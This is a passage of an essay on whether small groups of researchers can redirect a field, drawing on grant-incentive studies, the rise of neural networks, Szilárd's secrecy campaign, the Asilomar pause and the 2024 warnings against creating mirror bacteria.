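Winning a grant changed what scientists worked on. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared applicants whose proposals had been judged equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget constraints. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. This is a problem for anyone who wants to redirect a field, because the change has to last.

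Myers found that the scientists who pursued grants for set topics tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the higher price. The price may also be unusually high in his data, and might be lower for a fashionable topic. NIH staff told him they often write calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which suggests that many calls concern topics scientists already liked less.

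### What researchers lose when they move

Researchers who change topics give up more than money. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how a paper's impact changes as its author moves away from earlier work. They compared the journals a new paper cites with those the author's earlier papers cited. The size of the move, or pivot, is one minus the cosine similarity (a standard measure of overlap) of the two lists. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. If an author used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

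Across millions of papers, Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots were associated with less impact. About 7 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of those with the largest. The penalty had grown over the previous five decades.

Researchers may change topic because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers who moved because of outside events. Some had to leave an area after other people's papers in it were retracted, and many moved into COVID-19 research when the pandemic began. Their papers showed a pivot penalty too.

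A reviewer of an earlier version of the study, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought that it paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. The reviewer also questioned measuring pivots by journals rather than fields. That objection is especially relevant to AI, where safety and capabilities researchers publish at many of the same conferences. An AI researcher could switch between capabilities and safety while still citing papers from the same conferences, and the measure would record almost no pivot.

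Citations are also a poor guide to the value of research on a danger. A paper that few people cite may still prevent an accident, and if a topic is neglected, there are few people to cite it. But researchers' careers depend on citations, so the citation penalty for changing topics helps explain why they stay on their own. The penalty also weakens one argument for recruiting leading researchers. Ruthenis stressed that top researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median one, but some of that productivity comes from knowing one topic very well, and they will lose part of it if they move to another.

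### Moving 100 researchers or training 100 newcomers

Suppose a funder wants 100 more people to work on a new topic and can either move established researchers or train new ones. Myers's published estimate is a ratio, so the dollar figures here come from his earlier accounts. In a draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year. For 100 researchers, that is $100 million a year, or $500 million over five years, for a move of only one standard deviation. In 2019 Myers wrote that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for changing their work by 30 percent, or $400 million for 100 researchers. The two figures describe different moves and predate the published article, so they give only a rough idea of the cost.

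If training a newcomer takes five years and costs $100,000 a year, training 100 costs $50 million, an eighth of the $400 million. If half the trainees leave for other work, the funder has to train 200 to keep 100, which costs $100 million. On these numbers, an established researcher would have to be worth four to eight newcomers for the two options to be equally good value.

Some will be. They can also start at once, which matters if the danger is less than five years away. The $400 million compensates people for the trouble of moving and also pays for staff, equipment and experiments. The comparison depends most on whether the researchers' groups change topic with them. If each of the 100 leads a group of ten who all switch too, the funder gets 1,100 people for about $360,000 each, less than the price of a newcomer. If the group members carry on with their old projects, the funder pays $4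 million for each person who moves.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that everyone willing to move gets a grant. If only one applicant in four wins, each grant must be $16 million for an applicant's expected award to be $4 million. The same $400 million would then attract 100 applicants but fund the research of only 25.

The funder can spend less by targeting researchers whose work is already close to safety. In the invented field of 50,000 people used earlier, 49,000 do not work on safety, and the closest 1 percent of them would be 490 people. Myers's results suggest that these 490 would be far more likely to respond than the rest, and for less money. But they would also be changing their work the least, and some would have moved without the money. If the funder wants a different kind of safety research from what they would naturally do, it has to pay more or train newcomers.

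Money can bring more people to a topic, mostly by attracting new ones, and in that sense the numbers support the larger-share claim. If the claim means that existing researchers should change direction, acting on it would cost more than a simple head count suggests. The small-group claim depends entirely on how many people follow a leader. Myers's study does not measure this, because he estimated what individual applicants want and not what happens to the people around them.

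### Crowding

Researchers who change topics, or who start in a new direction, still need the rest of the field to notice. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, the same well-known papers remain the most cited, and new papers become less likely to disrupt existing work. New papers that do become highly cited seldom get there by gathering attention gradually.

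Chu and Evans used two main measures of how fixed a field's most-cited papers are. The Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes, measures how unequally papers share citations. It is 0 when every paper gets the same number and approaches 1 when a few papers get nearly all of them. The other measure, a rank correlation, shows how closely the 50 most-cited papers keep the same order over time. A value of 1 means the order has not changed, and a value near 0 means a paper's earlier rank barely helps predict its later one.

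They think the cause is limited attention. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) explains the hypothesis that readers who face too many papers stop judging each one on its merits and instead compare it with ideas they already know. A larger field makes this worse. Suppose every researcher reads 200 new papers a year. A colleague has a 20 percent chance of having read the paper you want to discuss if the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only a 2 percent chance if it publishes 10,000. The larger field may have ten times as many researchers, so the average paper is read as often, but the people who have read it rarely meet. Researchers in that field are then left with older papers as the ones they have all read.

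A large field may be settled for reasons other than its size. Chu and Evans acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule out the effect of time. A young field may try many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, and then grow because that approach works. In that case, the approach's success would explain why the field is both large and settled, and making the field smaller would not help new ideas. Researchers who cite the same papers may also be working on different topics, since a standard method can be used for very different purposes.

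AI tools may be concentrating research further. In a study of 41 million papers, described in *How Science Plays Things Too Safe* (2026), Evans and other colleagues found that researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers and advanced faster in their careers. But the tools favoured work in established fields over exploring new ideas.

If Chu and Evans are right about the effects of a field's size, giving existential risk a larger share of research could entrench mistakes. A large increase in funding for AI safety will produce many more papers, which will make whatever the field then regards as its classics harder to displace, even if they are wrong about where the danger lies. Funding several separate groups with their own meetings and students would be safer than funding one large programme. A small group has its best chance of setting a field's direction before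 the money arrives.

### How far the results apply to AI

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from biomedicine, where most scientists work in small, fairly independent subfields, each with its own leaders. They expect that where research needs very expensive equipment, the rules for sharing it will favour insiders, and that change may be easier where people work alone or in very small groups. AI has both kinds of research. Training one of the largest models takes computing power that only a few organisations can afford, but a student with a modest budget can study the behaviour of a model someone else has released.

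New methods may also spread faster in AI. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds Chu and Evans's hypothesis "very plausible" but makes an exception for tools that individuals or small laboratories can easily test. One of its two examples is deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The exception probably helps capabilities research more than safety research, because a researcher can show in an afternoon that a new method improves a model's test score, while showing that a method would keep a future system from causing a disaster is much harder.

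The growth of AI matters more than either of these, because a growing field can change direction without anybody changing topic. Suppose the invented field doubles from 50,000 people to 100,000 in five years, and 10 percent of the newcomers go into safety. The number of safety researchers rises from 1,000 to 6,000, and their share from 2 percent to 6 percent, even if no established researcher switches. In a field like this, Myers's high prices apply to a shrinking share of researchers, and influencing which topics students choose does more to redirect the field than persuading professors to change theirs.

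Many AI researchers work for companies. Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for industrial research, and Myers studied scientists who choose their own projects. A company can assign its staff to a new topic without offering anyone four times the funding, so a few executives could move hundreds of people in a month. This would cost much less than any change of topic in the NIH data. The move would also be easier to undo, because the same executives can move everyone back when a competitor releases a better product.

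## How neural networks went from a minority approach to the main method of AI

The rise of neural networks is the best-known candidate for a case in which a few researchers redirected AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. It learns from examples by changing the weights whenever its output is wrong. For decades most AI researchers preferred the *symbolic* approach, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the program derives conclusions from them. Today nearly every prominent AI system is a neural network. People usually credit this change to Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few colleagues, who kept working on neural networks when hardly anyone else would.

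### What Minsky and Papert proved in 1969

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple images. The US Office of Naval Research paid for it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the symbolic approach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a book-length critique. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) separates what Minsky and Papert proved from what they only suspected.

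The proofs concerned perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. The simplest example is a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should fire when exactly one of them is 1. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It fires for either input alone only if w₁ > *t* and w₂ > *t*, and it doesn't fire when both inputs are 0 only if *t* ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

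Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The total is 1 when only one input is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are, so the output fires only when exactly one input is 1.

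Minsky and Papert also proved that a single-layer perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even only if at least one of its units takes input from the entire image. This defeats the purpose of a machine meant to combine many small local observations. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people also can't see at a glance whether a number of dots is odd or even.

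Neural-network researchers already knew that more layers would help but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert expected multilayer networks to disappoint too. Olazaran stresses that this was an intuitive judgement, not a theorem, yet many readers took Minsky and Papert's book as proof that the whole approach had failed. Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), attributed that reading to the growing authority of symbolic AI. Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay republished by The Daily Papert, that he and Minsky had really shown "something much less than this".

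Minsky and Papert set out to stop research on neural networks, partly, they later said, to keep money and effort from being wasted on it. The research mostly stopped, and they probably made the retreat faster and more complete, but it had started before their book appeared. By the mid-1960s two of the main American groups had moved to other work, and Rosenblatt could not get the large grants he wanted. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which provided about three-quarters of US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974, had chosen the symbolic approach. Minsky and Papert's arguments had also circulated for years before publication, and Olazaran thinks they contributed to the retreat.

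### A revival that did not last

In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson organised a meeting in La Jolla, California, that brought together biologists, physicists and computer scientists interested in networks. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between the two approaches, reports that the resulting group called its subject "parallel distributed processing" to escape the bad reputation of the older name, connectionism. The group published two influential volumes in 1986.

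The same year, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method, called back-propagation, for training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Seppo Linnainmaa had already formulated the method in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and LeCun in 1985. Werbos met so much resistance to using it for neural networks that he made no progress, whereas Rumelhart and Hinton had a group working with them at a time when the field was losing confidence in hand-written rules.

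Neural network research grew very fast after that. Olazaran reports that, by one count, the number of published researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. At a 1986 meeting in Snowbird, Utah, a speaker mentioned that someone called Widrow had done similar work in 1963. Bernard Widrow, who had left the field twenty years earlier, was in the audience and had to raise his hand because nobody recognised him. A study for DARPA (formerly ARPA) proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, less than a third of the proposed annual rate.

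By 1988 so many researchers were working on neural networks that the field might have seemed redirected. But from about 1995 to 2007, as Cardon and colleagues describe, conferences rejected papers on neural networks and institutions rarely supported them. A computer-vision researcher told them that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. Many people had moved to support-vector machines, a technique from 1992 that did very well on small datasets and came with a mathematical guarantee. Training one is like rolling a ball into a bowl, which has a single lowest point (mathematicians call this *convex*). Training a neural network is more like rolling a ball through a mountain range, where it may settle in a valley much higher than the lowest one.

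### The Canadian programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments, foundations and private donors support, had backed Hinton since 1987. In 2004 he, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, with a budget of about $10 million over ten years. Hinton ran it until 2013. Its early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, according to CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). A week-long summer school with 28 places followed in 2005. According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the school has since had more than 2,700 students, and CIFAR has renewed the programme four times, most recently in 2025.

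If twenty members had shared the budget equally, each would have had $50,000 a year, enough for a student and some travel but not for a laboratory. Cardon and colleagues write that the group's only support came from CIFAR, which probably overstates CIFAR's role. Canada's research council for the natural sciences had also funded Hinton, and LeCun had developed his best-known network, which read handwritten postcodes, at AT&T's Bell Labs. CIFAR's contribution was to give scattered researchers a reason to keep meeting and a way to recruit students, much as Cold Spring Harbor had done for the phage group.

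The group also campaigned for its approach. Hinton introduced the label "deep learning" in 2006, which made having many layers sound like an advantage and rival methods sound shallow. When the main machine-learning conference rejected the group's papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there. In a talk at the meeting called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that if networks worked well without a theoretical guarantee, researchers should doubt the theory that required one.

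### The 2012 result and the turn that followed

One contest result converted far more people than the campaign did. Li Fei-Fei and her colleagues had built ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs labelled by thousands of paid online workers. The annual contest used 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network whose five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test images. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 percent.

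One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the announcement stunned the specialists. They had spent years designing ways to detect edges and corners, and could explain each step. The winning network, which had tens of millions of weights, had learned to detect such features in training. By 2014, according to the contest's organisers, almost every team used neural networks. Google had bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and Facebook had hired LeCun to run its AI research.

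Citations give a less dramatic picture. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to two large sets of publications, one on neural networks and one on symbolic AI. Neural networks were cited more until the early 1960s, then symbolic AI was cited more for about thirty years. Neural networks moved clearly ahead again in the mid-1990s, during years that their leading supporters remember as a winter. The comparison ends in 2005, so it doesn't cover the turn to neural networks after 2012.

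Neural networks could have been well ahead of symbolic AI and still out of fashion among machine learning researchers, because the two sets leave out support-vector machines. The database also covers all of science, and many engineers were probably using small networks as an ordinary tool. If so, Hinton's circle was the most ambitious part of a much larger group of users, and the story that a handful of people kept the idea alive is true only of large, many-layered networks.

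### Would the hardware have done it anyway?

In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. They need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, most of which a machine can do at the same time. Ordinary processors were poor at this, but graphics processors, developed for video games, were very good at it. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later other researchers did comparable work on three machines with graphics processors.

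The timing fits her argument well. Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 result in which graphics processors trained a network up to 70 times faster. Krizhevsky's network took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. If the cards gave the same speedup, training without them would have taken more than a year. LeCun's postcode network had learned from 9,298 images in the late 1980s, about a hundredth of the number in the contest. According to the researcher who was in the room, Li asked LeCun whether the 2012 network was fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun said it was exactly the same.

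He was exaggerating a little. The 2012 network used a simpler kind of unit that members of the group had been promoting for a few years, and in one of Krizhevsky's tests that unit made training about six times faster. This helped, though much less than the graphics processors did. The group did not produce the processors or the photographs.

Independent work also suggests that someone else would have made neural networks succeed. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, was not part of the CIFAR programme, but Dan Cireşan and colleagues there were training networks on graphics processors by 2010. In 2011 they won a contest for recognising traffic signs with a higher score than the average human tester. The 2009 speed-up is weaker evidence because it came from the Stanford laboratory of Andrew Ng, who was a member of the CIFAR programme.

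### The outcome, the date or the leaders

If CIFAR had turned Hinton down in 2004, graphics processors and the laboratory in Lugano would still have existed, and so would ImageNet, which Li built for other reasons. Someone would very likely have won the ImageNet contest with a neural network within a few years of 2012, and the other teams would have copied it just as quickly. At a guess, the programme brought this forward by perhaps two to five years. Ten or twenty years is hard to believe, because a rival group was already winning similar contests in 2011.

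If everybody had given up on large networks in 1995, the delay could have been much longer. The published methods would have survived, but the practical knowledge of how to make them work might not have, and the Lugano group would not have been working on them either. So it mattered much more that somebody persisted than who it was.

The small group's work on neural networks determined who later led the field. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and former members of their research programme went on to run research at large companies. Canada built a national AI strategy around researchers who were already there. This case partly supports the claim that a small group can redirect a field. The change has lasted, and the group probably made it happen sooner, but by less than the usual account implies.

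The group tried for years to persuade the field's leaders, as the claim's second premise describes, and failed. They succeeded mainly by beating the leaders on a test the leaders had already accepted. The research also did not go entirely in the direction they intended. The goals of the 2004 proposal were to discover how the brain learns and to build machines that learn, but the companies that adopted the method cared mostly about building the machines. Hinton now urges far more work on keeping AI under control. In an interview quoted by Sandusky, he asked how many people are working on making these systems better and how many on preventing them "from getting out of control".

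Persistence alone explains little of neural networks' success, because researchers on the losing side were persistent too. Douglas Lenat and his team spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into a symbolic system called Cyc, which, according to Cardon and colleagues, everyone in AI admired and no one used. If cheap chips had been better suited to logical rules than to multiplication, historians might now be praising Lenat instead.

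### Whether a small group could do it now

Krizhevsky used two consumer graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars each. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million. The CIFAR programme's entire ten-year budget was about a seventeenth of that.

Companies took a larger role in AI research soon after 2012. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since deep learning took off. It attributes this to unequal access to computing power. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 percent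 in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

In 2020 most conference papers still had no author from a company. Universities were still doing AI research, but they had stopped building the largest systems, which other researchers study and imitate. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. This may be partly because companies hire people whose work would be widely cited anywhere, but the effect on what students read is the same.

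The AI Index counted nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 as coming from industry, up from about 60 percent the year before. Hemmadi (2025) reports that Google also donated half of the $20 million budget for a research group at the University of Toronto. The money, given in honour of an academic pioneer, is twice the budget of the original CIFAR programme, and the university is recruiting a researcher to lead the group.

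Small teams can still change common practice when they can test an idea cheaply. In late 2024 Keller Jordan and a few collaborators published Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. They had developed it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it improved the record by a factor of about 1.35. In early 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computing as the standard rule to reach the same result. That July, less than a year after Muon was published, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which it had trained with a version of Muon. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and was one of the largest openly available models.

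The parallel with 2012 is close, including the public contest and the indisputable score. But Muon let Moonshot do the same work for half the computing bill, which a company needs no persuading to accept. A small group could just as easily publish a method that makes models safer but raises that bill by 20 percent. To get it into the largest models, however, the group would have to convince the people who decide how a company uses its computers, or get a law passed that requires the method.

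## Scientists who tried to turn their own fields away from a danger

A few scientists have asked their colleagues to stop work they feared could end in catastrophe, whereas the phage group and the neural-network researchers wanted their colleagues to take up something new. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep results on nuclear fission out of print. In 1974 eleven scientists called for a pause in some genetic engineering, and in 2024 thirty-eight warned against building bacteria from mirror-image molecules.

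Such attempts are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including Szilárd's campaign and the 1970s pause.

Stopping work is harder than starting it in one respect, because one refusal can be enough to defeat a pause, while a group with a new method can ignore everyone who refuses to use it. If ten laboratories could each do a dangerous experiment, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of honouring a pause, the chance that all ten honour it is about 60 percent. With a hundred laboratories, it is less than 1 percent.

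### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Szilárd left Germany for London in 1933 and soon had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom splits when a neutron hits it, and releases more neutrons as it splits, these can split other atoms. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split in this way. A chain reaction in uranium could keep itself going only if

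ν × p ≥ 1

where ν is the average number of neutrons that each split atom releases and p is the fraction of them that split another atom. If ν is 2.5, p has to be at least 40 percent. If ν is 1.5, p has to be at least 67 percent, which is much harder because uranium and the materials around it absorb many neutrons. A routine-looking measurement of ν was therefore also military intelligence.

By then Szilárd was in New York, working in borrowed laboratory space at Columbia University. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, and suggested that physicists might keep such results to themselves. In March, experiments at Columbia showed that fission does release neutrons. Szilárd and a few fellow émigrés, including Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf, then proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was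 first, but ask the editors not to print them. Enrico Fermi, who led another team at Columbia, disliked the idea but went along with it.

In early April, Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. His group had already announced that fission releases neutrons, and an American news service had reported similar work, so he saw little point in silence. On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but either number made a chain reaction look possible. The Columbia physicists published their results too. Within days, German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the army about uranium.

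Katja Grace studied the campaign for MIRI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody had separately vetted them. She concluded that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. More likely, it brought those programmes forward by some months. Hahn and Strassmann's discovery was already public, and physicists in several countries had seen at once that a chain reaction might follow.

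Szilárd had more success after war broke out. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 he and Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that pure graphite would work. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi thought this absurd but gave way when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilárd's side. That summer Gregory Breit, another physicist, organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on uranium before printing them. The secrecy was voluntary at first but became compulsory when the government took over the work.

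Of the withheld results, the graphite figure is the most likely to have affected the war. Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got a much higher absorption, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. If Fermi's figure had been in print, Bothe would presumably have looked for his mistake. But the historian Mark Walker has argued that German army scientists knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because they expected it to cost less. In that case, publication would have mattered much less. Grace thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have made much difference, because the project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

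In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, concluded from this secrecy that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilárd wanted to keep the bomb from Germany and was willing to help the United States build one. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the danger. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace found that the letter led to a government committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb. Historians usually give more credit to a 1941 British report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible.

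In 1945 Szilárd opposed using the bomb on Japan but could not prevent it. According to Physics Today, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had once wanted to imprison him as a security risk. In 1939 a few physicists could still decide among themselves what to publish, but once the army had taken over the field, Szilárd, who had thought of the chain reaction, had almost no influence on how his government used it.

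### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*, and insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

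In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method, and James Watson. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause.

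About 140 people, most of them biologists, attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the pause with safeguards that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Some safeguards were physical, such as sealed rooms. Others were biological, and Sydney Brenner in particular argued for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Participants still opposed attempting a few of the most dangerous experiments. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without special rules, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that recommendations would become law.

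The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, setting four levels of physical containment, requiring weakened bacteria for riskier work and banning some experiments. They bound only NIH-funded researchers, though other agencies adopted them and companies generally said they would comply. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from the beginning of 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most ordinary experiments. The pause had lasted seven months and the strict rules about two and a half years. A looser version of the guidelines is still in force.

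One explanation for the loosening is that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to survive poorly in the gut, and nobody had fallen ill. The other, which the historian Susan Wright has stressed, is that universities and companies were competing to exploit the technique. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their collaborators made human insulin in bacteria. Both explanations are probably right. The new evidence did justify looser rules, but with so much money at stake, nobody can tell whether the rules would have stayed strict if the evidence had shown more danger.

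Critics also object to who made the decisions. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda so that participants could concentrate on laboratory accidents. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The objection is serious because the people who decided that the danger was manageable also wanted to get back to work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about half a year while a panel of local residents considered whether to allow them. The panel allowed the research on somewhat stricter terms than the NIH's, which suggests that outsiders could have taken part earlier without doing the research serious harm.

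On the other hand, biologists may have obeyed the pause because it came from colleagues who had to stop their own experiments too, and a demand from outsiders would have been easier to dismiss.

MIRI also published Grace's case study of the Asilomar conference, which she did to check whether it deserves its reputation as a success. Asilomar's effect on safety is hard to judge, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than the signatories had feared. The conference is better evidence that scientists can get colleagues to stop experiments while they find out how large a risk is.

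### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, says scientists might be able to in the next ten to 30 years.

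The idea first attracted biologists partly because it seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm in *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis. They thought mirror organisms would not interact with the rest of life, so industry could grow them without worrying about infection. But immune systems recognise bacteria largely by molecular shape, as do the viruses and predators that keep bacterial numbers down. Immune systems may therefore be unable to fight an organism that viruses cannot infect. Most antibiotics would probably fail too, because they also depend on shape. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, but if it found enough, little might stop it from spreading through people, animals and crops.

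Scientists had warned about mirror life long before most of the research on it began. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first warning to 1992. Funders in the European Union, the United States and China still paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. That year the US National Science Foundation made two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

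Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of four lead researchers on a foundation grant for mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Common Dreams, citing the *Guardian*, reports that she changed direction in 2023 after studying the risks. In December 2024 she was the lead author of a warning in *Science*, accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages. The warning had 38 authors working in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's release *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024). They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had earlier hoped to create such organisms, and Church was among the signatories.

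The warning seems to have had its intended effect on laboratories. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no known group was trying to build a mirror organism. According to the Congressional Research Service, some scientists questioned raising an alarm before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or dangerous. The service adds that a moratorium in one country could drive researchers to another.

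Institutions have responded more slowly, mostly with statements. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists many of them. The British government's science office held an expert meeting in January 2025. Participants wanted an international agreement to monitor the research but noted that "bad actors" could ignore it. That June, nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where the scientists and ethicists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. In September, Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the *Science* paper's recommendations. In February 2026, a Chinese arms-control association and NTI, the American security organisation, jointly called for international frameworks. The scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General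 published a briefing in March.

The strongest government measure came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to that category. Researchers who unexpectedly come across such work in a federal project and fail to report it may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The policy does not generally prohibit purely computational design, and the government says it would need further legislation to stop privately funded research.

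The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder, has refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms, according to *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by the co-hosts of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium but that no binding worldwide ban exists. Scientists also disagree about how early in the research to draw a red line. Mirror molecules can make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation, identifies a ribosome (the cell's protein factory) that can make mirror proteins as a crucial missing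 step toward a mirror organism. Such a ribosome would presumably also be useful to drug makers, so stopping before that step would give up some benefit, whereas stopping just before the complete organism would give up very little.

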